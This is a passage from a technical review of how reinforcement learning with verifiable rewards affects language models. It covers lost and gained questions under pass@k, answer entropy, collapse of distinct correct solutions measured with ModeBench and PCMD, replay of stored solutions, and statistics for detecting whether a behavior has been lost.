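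To test whether such losses are inevitable, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems. One copy had supervised training on worked solutions, and the other had RLVR with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each copy then made 256 attempts at every test question.

| Test | Supervised: gained | Supervised: lost | DAPO: gained | DAPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
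| AMC 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| MATH500 | 15 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

With one attempt at Minerva, DAPO was ahead by 40.8% to 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised training was ahead by 66.9% to 55.2%.

The supervised model also lost questions, but its totals did not show the losses. Its coverage of OlympiadBench rose from 78.2% to 81.8% even though it lost 25 questions. On a sixth test, AIME 2024, it lost four questions and gained four, so it solved 19 of 30 both before and after training.

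The comparison isn't quite fair to DAPO, because supervised training shows a model solutions it might never have found, while RLVR uses only what the model writes itself. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, 2025) tested how much this matters by training a small model on a stronger model's answers, but only to questions the small model could already solve. Accuracy rose, but the range of solvable questions did not meaningfully increase. They concluded that supervised training widens that range only when it brings in new knowledge.

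### More random words, fewer different answers

Wu and colleagues also compared two kinds of entropy, using 32 answers to each question:

- **Token entropy** is the policy entropy of a language model, averaged over all positions in an answer.
- **Answer entropy** is the entropy of the final results. If 16 answers end in "12" and 16 in "15", it is 0.69, however differently the model words the reasoning.

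ProRL's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The fall in answer entropy is equivalent to going from about 3.7 equally common answers per question to 1.9. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO changed in the same way: its token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and its answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. Someone who checked only token entropy would have concluded that both models had become more exploratory.

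The two measures can diverge because a model can vary its wording, the order of its steps or its checks and still arrive at the same result every time. But in the AceReason and Skywork models, both fell.

A fall in answer entropy can be good. These questions have one right answer, and Wu and colleagues point out that concentrating on it is useful. ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% on the same tests. Answer entropy also counts wrong and unfinished answers, so it would drop sharply if a model stopped making mistakes. But it would be just as low if the model settled on a wrong answer.

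### How many of the losses are real?

A question counts as lost if the starting model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. This can happen by chance even when training hasn't changed the model's chance of solving the question. Suppose both models have a 1/n chance of solving a question on each attempt, and each gets n attempts. The starting model has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%, of solving it at least once, and the trained model has about a 37% chance of failing every time. Multiplying these chances shows that about 23% of such questions would appear to be lost.

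But the two models in this example are interchangeable, so another 23% would appear to be gained. Such noise should produce about as many gains as losses, but ProRL-1.5B-v2 had 48 gains and 175 losses. If each of those 223 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the expected number of losses would be about 112, with a standard deviation of 7.5. The actual number is 8.5 standard deviations higher, which rules out noise as the whole explanation. Questions whose success rate stayed the same can account for at most roughly 48 of the losses. The other 127 or so need another cause, although the counts aren't enough to identify which losses these are.

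The same calculation gives much weaker results for some of the other models:

| Trained model | Losses above an even split, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 9.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 5.7 |
| AceReason-7B | 3.1 |
| AceReason-14B | 2.7 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 1.1 |
| OVR-7B | 0.4 |

The losses are well established for ProRL and Skywork and fairly likely for the AceReason models. Chance could easily explain both the small excess of losses for the last three models and the exchange of two questions for two others in the typing-error test.

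For a single question, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give an exact calculation. Suppose one model solves a question c times in 256 attempts and the other never does. If their success rates are equal, the chance that all c successes fall to the first model is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

If the starting and trained models are equally likely to solve a question and get the same number of attempts, the chance that all the successes come from the starting model is 50% for one success, 25% for two and 3% for five. So a question that the starting model solved only once is very poor evidence of a loss. Even a real loss may be partial, because a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 in 2,700.

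#### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts is also more likely to get a question right by luck. In mathematics, the grading program usually checks only the final answer, so a response with faulty reasoning counts as correct if it ends in the right number. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model that hit the right one by luck once in 1,000 attempts on average would be credited with solving the question 64% of the time at k = 1,024, and almost always at k = 8,192. Rare mistakes by the grading program have the same effect, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

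This probably favors the starting model, because its final answers are more scattered. Some of the lost questions may be ones it got right only by chance. The concern is greatest for tasks with few possible answers. On a task about family relationships, Wu and colleagues' starting model scored 14% with one attempt and 100% with 1,024, while ProRL scored 84% and 88%. The answer is typically a single word such as "aunt", so a model that tried enough different words would eventually get every question right.

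Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for questions that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, the base model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so on five of six questions and the trained model on four of six, after an ambiguous seventh was left out. The pattern also held in programming, where a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess. Lucky guesses are therefore a poor explanation for the overall trend. But the hand checks covered few questions and used fewer attempts per question than the 8,192 that Wu and colleagues used.

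### Why hard questions drop out

In theory, RLVR should not make a model lose any question it could already solve. Wu and colleagues prove that with a reward of 0 or 1 and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. Pass@k would then never fall for any k. Real training departs from this ideal because it samples only a few answers to each question and uses the same network for all questions.

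Kim and colleagues describe how this can hurt hard questions. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of cases, and GRPO then learns nothing from it. Easier questions in the same batch usually produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, so they determine how the network changes. Those changes can make the rare correct answer to the hard question even less likely. (Tomihari's finding that rewarding a token in one text tends to raise its probability in others fits this account.)

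They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math by grouping 500 test questions according to how often the model solved them in 256 attempts:

| Successes before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 65 to 128 | 83.3% of questions rose to 129 or more, 1.3% fell to a lower group |
| 1 to 4 | 61.1% stayed in the group, 16.7% fell to zero |

The contrast between the groups is convincing, but the 16.7% is weak evidence of loss, because testing the same model twice could have moved a similar share of questions to zero successes. If a question's true success rate is 1 in 256, a second set of 256 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes. At 4 in 256, the chance is about 2%.

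Chen and colleagues offer stronger evidence from an experiment. Their argument starts with the formula for pass@k. If the model solves a question once in eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that question can make the model answer it more reliably but can hardly raise pass@256. The training can still narrow the model's output and make it worse at other questions, which they call overtraining.

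To test it, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one group of questions at a time. The copy that learned only from questions with no success in eight attempts ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on harder tests. The copies that learned from questions the model already solved more often could show progressively larger declines. (The all-failure questions had an effect here because the method penalizes each wrong answer directly, where GRPO would have given it an advantage of zero.)

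In ordinary training, the last 15 of 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues' method, which gives most weight to unsolved questions, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four of their tests, though its pass@1 was somewhat lower than the best alternative's. On OlympiadBench, the trained model and the base model both had a pass@256 of 78.5%, but they may not have solved the same questions.

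### Answers that come and go during training

*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 reasoning models with the models they came from, using each model's single most predictable answer to every question rather than many attempts. Some of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning and others with supervised training. Depending on the model, an average of 6.1% to 16.0% of the questions across three tests went from right to wrong. One 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on OlympiadBench, even though 9.2% of the questions went from right to wrong.

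These losses are easier to reverse than those in Wu and colleagues' study. If a model's preferred answer changes, the old one may still come up on the second or third attempt. Li and colleagues also saved eight versions of a model during training and found that answers switched back and forth between right and wrong, so keeping old versions is one practical way to recover lost answers. Spreading 64 attempts over the eight versions raised the share of AIME 2024 questions solved by more than 19 percentage points compared with using only the last version for all 64.

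In the most striking case, a model answered 56.1% of the questions in the GPQA test correctly in at least one saved version but incorrectly in the last. This figure should be read with care because GPQA has four answer options per question, so guessing can produce a high figure. A model that guessed at random would be right at least once in eight versions on 90% of the questions and right in the last version on 25%, a difference of 65 points. On the two other tests in the main comparison, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the figure ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%.

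### Does RLVR narrow what a model can do or expand it?

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already reach. To support this, they showed on only two AIME problems that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was already likely to write them. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for arithmetic, finding that the training changes a model's final output but not how the network represents reasoning errors internally.

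Other researchers disagree, and some of Wu and colleagues' own results support them. On a graph-coloring task with 20 points, ProRL solved every question within eight attempts, while the starting model reached only 90% after 4,096. On boxnet, a planning task, ProRL still led the starting model 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues had adjusted the checking program to accept the starting model's answer formats, so formatting alone is unlikely to explain these leads.

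Sharpening existing skills can also make new questions solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks with every step. If a question takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The question goes from unsolvable in practice to fairly easy without the model learning a new skill.

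Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, try to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. They calculate the expected change in a token's score before the network converts scores into probabilities:

expected change = η · π(v) · [ (1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u) ]

Here π(v) is the token's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, η sets the size of each update, and the sum covers all other tokens u. Because π(v) multiplies the whole update, a token's probability barely changes when it is near zero, even if the token would lead to the best answer. Early training therefore favors tokens that are already common and rewarded, which can shrink the range of solvable questions. Once those tokens' probabilities are close to their maximum, an occasional sample of a better, rarer token can start to raise that token's probability,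 so on this account long training expands the range. Yao and colleagues cite ProRL, which reports that prolonged training reaches new solutions.

The measurements so far mostly show the opposite order. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@256 fell faster later in training. Chen and colleagues found that the number of newly solved questions peaked early, while losses kept growing. When Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, the number of lost OlympiadBench questions rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, and the number gained fell from 13 to 5. These runs may have been too short to reach the second stage, but ProRL's run was long, and its second version still lost more than three questions for each one it gained.

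How a model is trained may matter more than how long it is trained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR can't expand the range of questions a model can solve, because the model has no successful answers to learn from on the questions that most need new reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results support changing which questions a model trains on. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the dispute unresolved.

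How much the losses matter depends on how people use the model. Most users ask a question once. Retention was 93% to 99% in the six comparisons of text models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model. Few people would give up that improvement to keep questions that the starting model solved once in several thousand attempts. The losses matter more to someone who can run many attempts and check the answers automatically, for example when searching for a proof or a program. The model may also have lost all but one of its correct solutions to a question that counts as retained.

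All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. Wu and colleagues counted kept and lost questions only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' pass@k comparisons stop at 32 billion. Retention was higher at 14 billion than at 1.5 billion, but the models also differ in training recipes and starting points, so size may not be the reason. *LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised training at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and found that RLVR's advantage narrowed substantially at the largest size. It interprets RLVR's benefit there as more efficient sampling rather than new ability. None of these studies shows whether the largest commercial models lose questions in the same way.

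## Counting the different correct answers a model gives

Many questions have several correct answers, or several ways to reach the same answer. Neither pass@k nor retention measures how many of them a model still gives. Measuring this loss requires a program that identifies which solution the model gave and checks whether it is correct.

### Five tasks with identifiable solutions

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built such tasks for ModeBench, a benchmark they introduced in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. In one task, the model colors numbered points so that no two connected points have the same color. One test problem has six points and three colors, written as 1, 2 and 3. The prompt gives the colors of points 1, 4 and 6, and the model has to fill in points 2, 3 and 5. Each of these is connected to a point with color 2, so it must be 1 or 3. Points 3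 and 5 are also connected to each other, so they must differ. That leaves four correct answers: 113, 131, 313 and 331. The checking program records which of them the model gave.

The other four tasks work the same way, each with its own rule for what counts as a different solution:

| Task | What the model produces | Correct answers differ if they have | Average known solutions, easiest level |
|---|---|---|---|
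| Graph coloring | Colors for the missing points | A different color at any point | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A calculation that reaches a target from given numbers | Different steps, ignoring the order of terms in sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a factor of each given number | A different list of factors | 229 |
| MathIR | A series of operations that solves an equation | Different equations along the way | 5.0 |
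| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutrition limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 |

Because of these rules, a reworded answer never counts as a new solution, and no second model is needed to judge whether two answers differ. The drawback is that the tasks are narrow and artificial.

### Two measures and what moves them

Let P be the chance that an answer is correct, and q_c the share of correct answers that use solution c. The two main measures are

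distinct@K = Σ_c [ 1 − (1 − P·q_c)^K ]

PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q_c²

Distinct@K is the expected number of different correct solutions among K answers. Dividing it by K gives the expected value of effective semantic diversity. Pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD) is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions. It equals one minus the Simpson index of the correct answers, so 1/(1 − PCMD) is the effective number of different solutions among them at q = 2.

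Here is a hypothetical example with two solutions, A and B, and K = 8:

| Model | Correct answers | Split between A and B | Distinct@8 | PCMD | B as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 50 to 50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| After training | 90% | 99 to 1 | 1.07 | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| After a gentler update | 90% | 90 to 10 | 1.53 | 0.18 | 9.0% |

Before training, each solution has a 5% chance per answer, which gives it a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight answers, so Distinct@8 is 0.67. After training, A is almost certain to appear and B has a 7% chance, so Distinct@8 is 1.07. Distinct@8 rises because the model is right more often, even though B is much less likely to appear. PCMD doesn't depend on how often the model is right, and it falls sharply.

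But a lower PCMD doesn't always mean that B has become rarer. With the gentler update in the bottom row, PCMD falls from 0.50 to 0.18, yet the model gives B almost twice as often. PCMD measures how concentrated the correct answers are, and d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that it doesn't establish that any solution has disappeared.

Like the Simpson index, PCMD ignores which solution has which share. If another update replaces B with a third correct solution, C, that also makes up 1% of correct answers, PCMD stays at 0.02 and distinct@8 stays at 1.07.

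PCMD improves on entropy, which measures the spread of wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026) compare two hypothetical models that are each right half the time and have two correct and two wrong answers. The first gives the correct answers 49% and 1% of the time and the wrong ones 25% each. The second gives the correct answers 25% each and the wrong ones 49% and 1%. Both have an entropy of 1.09, but PCMD is 0.04 for the first and 0.50 for the second.

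They also show that rewarding entropy directly can make a model much less accurate. On 64 problems that asked for combinations of coins with a given total, a small model trained with ordinary GRPO was right 98% of the time. When trained with an added entropy bonus, it solved only one of the 64 problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

### Fewer solutions after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on each ModeBench task with three RLVR algorithms: GRPO, a variant called Dr.GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are scarce. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model originally solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After Dr.GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

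They also subtracted pass@8 from distinct@8 to get the number of solutions beyond the first. With GRPO and Dr.GRPO, this number fell by 98% to 99% in a model with half a billion parameters and by 42% to 72% in two larger ones. Distinct@8 could still rise when accuracy improved enough, as in the example.

PCMD can only be computed for problems with at least two correct answers, so the averages before and after training can cover different problems. To check whether this mattered, d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 64 new answers to each graph and pantry problem and compared only the problems that the model answered correctly at least twice both before and after training. PCMD fell after Dr.GRPO in all 30 training runs, across all three models and both tasks.

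Zhou and Li (2026) provide independent evidence in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*. They used Countdown problems small enough for a program to list every solution, and tracked Qwen2.5-3B through training with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all solutions that appeared in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The later version still solved 64% of the problems that the earlier one had solved, but it produced only 31% of the individual solutions that the earlier one had found.

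Zhou and Li also tracked one strategy on a school-level word problem about cookies, which can be solved by working backward from the number of cookies left or by setting up an equation. A 7-billion-parameter base model worked backward in 10 of 64 attempts, and the version trained with RLVR never did. If the two models had been equally likely to work backward, the chance of all ten cases coming from the base model would be about 0.07%. Pass@64 was 100% for both models, so it did not reveal the loss of this strategy. Zhou and Li chose the problem as an illustration, so it provides little evidence about how often such losses happen.

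The model may still be able to carry out the missing strategies. In the Countdown run, Zhou and Li found 28 opening moves (a first number and operation) that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied the opening, the step-275 version completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 version. Asking the model to use a different method raised the share of solutions found by only 1.4 percentage points.

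### Commercial models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven commercial and other large models through their providers' services. The most striking result came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 128 graph problems at the third of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. All 1,024 of its colorings were correct, but eight answers to a problem contained an average of only 1.16 different colorings. Two correct answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time. If the model had chosen evenly among the valid colorings, the figure would have been about 19%.

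More attempts turned up few additional solutions. With 512 answers to each of 32 problems at the same level, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 1.72 different colorings. On the Python task, it gave an average of 1.34 different solutions out of about 355. Its answers varied more on PantryPlan, where it found between 4.9 and 6.9 of the 16 or 17 known ingredient sets, depending on the level. Across the tasks and levels where all seven models could be compared, average PCMD ranged from 0.14 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.32 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

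These results don't show that RLVR caused the sameness, because there was no earlier version of each model to compare with. Prompt wording also matters. Most of the prompts asked for exactly one answer, and the MathIR prompt included a hint about the order of operations. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed the hint, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost one more distinct solution per eight correct answers. For all 21 possible pairs of models, four answers from each model contained more distinct solutions than eight answers from one of them did on average.

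Newer models have since come out, including Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. *MKA* (2026) compares the quality of these four models' work on professional tasks, but it doesn't measure how many different solutions each model gives. The ModeBench figures may therefore no longer describe the best models.

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) collected 50 programs per problem from each of 24 models on 1,000 programming problems. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different programs after accounting for how similar they are. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was not in the ModeBench comparison, had the highest score of the models at 4.84, compared with 14.27 for human programmers.

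Jangra and Muresan point out that reproducing human approaches is a stricter requirement than matching the human diversity score. They therefore chose two human solutions with different approaches for each problem and checked whether a model used both. When the two approaches belonged to different broad families of algorithm, ten programs from Gemma 4 31B included both 28% of the time, compared with 70% for ten other human programs. The model reached 61% when the prompt asked it to make each new program different from the previous ones.

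### How an early favorite takes over

The reward in RLVR is the same for every correct answer, so it gives no reason to prefer A to B. The preference comes from the way training samples answers, in a feedback loop with four steps:

1. Suppose A and B start out equally likely. Among 16 answers to a question, four are correct, and by chance three of them use A and one uses B.
2. GRPO gives each of the four an advantage of 1.73. The total is 5.2 for A and 1.73 for B, so A gains more probability.
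3. The next group of answers is then likely to contain even more of A, which strengthens it again.
4. B eventually becomes so rare that it is missing from most groups. A solution with a 5% share appears in 56% of groups of 16, one with a 0.9% share in 13%, and one with a 0.1% share in 1.6%. When B is missing, it gets no reward, and the gains for A reduce its share further.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop with an equation. If p is the probability of a solution and a is its advantage, then

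rate of change of ln(p_A / p_B) = p_A · a_A − p_B · a_B

When A and B have equal positive advantages, the right-hand side is positive whenever A is more common than B. The more common solution's lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes a small simulation with three correct answers. Even when all three started out equally likely, GRPO ended up concentrating on one of them, determined by chance. Two training runs could therefore end with the same PCMD but keep different answers, which matters to anyone trying to preserve a particular solution.

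The collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable is certain only under idealized conditions. Their equation treats each solution as having its own adjustable score, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. The pull toward collapse also weakens as accuracy rises, since every advantage is zero when all the answers in a group are correct. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also changes the outcome. In the ideal case that Wu and colleagues analyzed, the split between correct answers would stay as it started, whether even or lopsided.

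In experiments with the half-billion-parameter model, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that the penalty worked well only where the starting model already gave varied answers. A strong penalty kept PCMD at 0.93 and pass@8 at 83% on PantryPlan, but the same penalty limited pass@8 to 21% on MathIR.

### Replaying one example of each solution

If rare solutions disappear because training stops sampling them, one remedy is to store them. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep a list for each training problem. The first time the model finds a new solution, they save that answer as an example, up to 16 per problem. Each training step then includes extra practice on the stored examples for one problem, with the loss

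L = −(1/n) Σ_c ln π(e_c) / length(e_c)

where n is the number of stored solutions, e_c is the example of solution c, and π(e_c) is the probability the model gives it. Every solution has the same weight whether the model found it once or a thousand times. A stored solution therefore keeps receiving a training signal even if the model no longer produces it unprompted.

They call the method Re:Dr when they add it to Dr.GRPO and Re:Max when they add it to MaxRL. The table shows how much replay improved the results on new test problems, averaged over tasks:

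| Model | Re:Dr, pass@8 | Re:Dr, PCMD | Re:Max, pass@8 | Re:Max, PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +34 points | +0.29 | +31 points | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44 points | +0.27 | +13 points | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +28 points | +0.13 | +15 points | +0.09 |

Re:Dr increased total running time by only 1.1% in one direct comparison. The extra solutions also helped when a problem changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew four correct colorings, then banned one color and checked whether any of the four was still valid. At least one was still valid about 20 percentage points more often with Re:Dr than with Dr.GRPO alone.

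Part of the improvement has little to do with keeping several solutions. A version that stored only the first solution to each problem achieved 58% of the PCMD gain in the smallest model. Ordinary training also did badly on some of these tasks, which left much room for improvement. In the smallest model's Python runs, only 1.5% of the groups contained both right and wrong answers, so Dr.GRPO had almost nothing to learn from. On standard mathematics tests, where all correct answers count as one solution, Re:Dr made a smaller difference, raising pass@32 on MATH-500 from 88.9% to 90.9%, and adding replay to MaxRL changed little.

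Replay can keep only solutions that the model samples during training, so a developer who wants any other solution would have to supply it another way. On MathIR, replay greatly improved accuracy, but PCMD stayed close to zero. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that a stored solution's probability can't fall to zero, but the proof assumes a simplified model with a fixed list. The guaranteed minimum could also be too small to be useful in practice.

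The method also depends on the rule for telling solutions apart. On harder Python problems, Re:Dr produced 0.42 more distinct solutions per eight answers than Dr.GRPO. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted a factor and its partner (such as 3 and 6 for 18) as the same solution, this gain disappeared.

More solutions are not always better, either. Replay trains the model equally on every answer that passes the check, including ones that are costly or risky in ways the checker doesn't test. The PantryPlan checker, for example, enforces the nutrition limits but not taste or food safety, so a new set of ingredients can count as a gain even if it tastes bad or is unsafe to eat.

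## How to test whether a named behavior has been lost

ModeBench can count solutions because a program recognizes each one. Few behaviors that developers care about come with such a program, but a developer can still count them one at a time, sometimes easily. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) checked whether successive versions of Anthropic's Claude keep a programmer's doctests, which are short examples in a Python function's documentation that also work as tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A team that tracked only code quality could have missed this change, because it affected how the models handled tests, not how well they wrote code.

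### The procedure

The comparison of an old and a new model takes five steps:

1. Before training, list the target behaviors and write down what counts as an instance of each.
2. Build a detector for each behavior. It can be a program, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.
3. Choose prompts on which the behaviors could reasonably appear, and give both models the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings.
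4. Run the same detectors on both sets of answers.
5. Report each behavior's rate in both models, the ratio of the new rate to the old one, the list of behaviors that no longer appear, and the lowest ratio (the worst retention) beside the average.

The list of behaviors has to be made before anyone sees the results, because in any large set the measured rates of a few will fall by chance, and someone who chooses afterward can always find one. The sampling settings also have to be the same in both tests. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every token some probability, so no answer of finite length has a probability of exactly zero. But many developers sample with a cutoff that discards unlikely tokens, which can make a rare answer impossible. If the cutoff differs between the two tests, its effect looks like an effect of training.

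Here is a hypothetical report on a chatbot for medical questions, based on 1,000 answers from each model. One answer can show several behaviors, so the rates don't add up to 100%.

| Behavior | Old rate | New rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends seeing a doctor | 40% | 60% | 1.50 |
| States how certain the answer is | 20% | 30% | 1.50 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 10% | 12% | 1.20 |
| Warns about drug interactions | 5% | 5% | 1.00 |
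| Points out a false assumption in the question | 2% | 0% | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **15.4%** | **21.4%** | **1.04** |

The average rate and the average ratio both rise, even though the new model never corrects a false assumption. The loss shows up in the worst retention, which is zero, and in the list of losses, which has one entry. The average ratio is the more misleading of the two averages because it looks like a measure of what the model kept. Capping each ratio at 1 before averaging prevents the gains from offsetting the loss and gives an average of 0.80.

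### How many answers to collect

As with pass@k, a behavior with a true rate s appears at least once in n independent answers with a chance of 1 − (1 − s)^n. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s)

| True rate | Answers needed for one behavior | Answers needed when testing 100 behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 377 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,598 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold to allow for testing many behaviors. With 149 answers, a behavior that still occurs at its 2% rate has about a 5% chance of not appearing. If we test 100 such behaviors, about five will look lost although nothing has changed. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 100 behaviors has a 0.05% chance of a false result. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

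The same formula gives a bound when the detector finds nothing. If n answers contain no instance, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The medical chatbot never corrected a false assumption in 1,000 answers, so its rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 corrections in a million answers.

These sample sizes assume that the developer knows the old rate, but that rate is usually an estimate too. In 149 answers, the old model would show a 2% behavior about three times, and three hits against none are weak evidence of a loss, just as they were for lost questions. Stronger evidence, such as five hits against none, takes about 250 answers from each model. If the developer is testing 100 behaviors, they need 11 hits against none, or about 550 answers from each model. A partial decline is harder to establish. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%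 at the usual 5% threshold, the developer needs about 2,300 answers from each model.

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the answers are independent. Suppose a behavior appears in every answer to two prompts out of 100 and in no answer to the others. Trying each prompt ten times gives 1,000 answers but only 100 independent chances to find the behavior, so adding new prompts usually helps more than repeating the same ones.

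### When the detector makes mistakes

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of real instances that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of other answers that it flags by mistake. Together they determine what the developer sees:

observed rate = sensitivity · s + false-alarm rate · (1 − s)

Take a fairly good detector with 90% sensitivity and 1% false alarms, and suppose the new model loses the behavior completely:

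| True rate before | Observed before | Observed after | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 1.0% | about 900 |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 1.00% | about 200,000 |

(The last column again gives an 80% chance of detection at the 5% threshold.) The loss of the 2% behavior is still visible, but it looks like a decline of about two thirds rather than a complete loss. The loss of the 0.1% behavior is nearly invisible because false alarms outnumber real instances by 11 to 1.

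A developer who knows the detector's two error rates can correct the observed rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. This removes the bias but not the noise. For rare behaviors, having a person read the flagged answers works better. In 10,000 answers from the old model, the detector would flag about 109, of which about nine are real. A person can read these in an afternoon, and the same check on the new model would find no real ones.

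The detector can also get worse when the model's style changes. If its sensitivity drops from 90% to 45% because the new model phrases the behavior differently, the measured rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9% even though the true rate is still 2%. The developer therefore has to check the detector against human labels on answers from both models.

### Rarer, available on request, or out of reach

A low count under ordinary prompts is compatible with three quite different situations:

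| State | Ordinary prompts | Direct requests and other help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer by default | Appears less often than before | Appears |
| Absent by default but available on request | No instances | Appears |
| Not obtainable by the prompts tried | No instances | No instances |

Only the right-hand column distinguishes a change of habit from something closer to a loss of ability. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 left out the test functions in Rust programs, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. All four versions can write correct Rust, so the first three most likely could have kept the tests but didn't by default.

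How the developer asks for the behavior makes a large difference. Zhou and Li found that supplying an opening move worked far better than asking for a different method. Repeating the same prompt may add little, as with GPT-5.6 Sol's graph colorings. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, can produce more solutions but sometimes lowers accuracy. A developer can reasonably start with a direct request, then ask for many different answers, raise the temperature, add examples to the prompt and finally supply an opening.

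Each step gives the model more help, so a success at a later step is weaker evidence that the model has kept the behavior. Almost any model can repeat an unpopular argument if the prompt contains it in full. A useful control is to give the same prompt to a model that never showed the behavior. If that model also produces it, the prompt explains the success.

Failure at every step still doesn't prove that the behavior is gone. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that searching for a behavior by optimizing the prompt or fine-tuning the model can turn up instances too rare to ever matter in use, and can also miss a behavior by searching in the wrong place or stopping at a poor solution. The test can therefore show at most that the behavior could not be obtained with the prompts tried, and this result is of little use unless the developer publishes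 those prompts.

### Scoring stored examples

Sampling is hopeless for an answer that a model gives once in a million attempts. A much cheaper check is to store good examples of the behavior before the update and compute the probability that each model gives them. For an answer made of the tokens x_1 to x_T,

ln P(answer) = Σ ln p( x_t | prompt, x_1, …, x_(t−1) )

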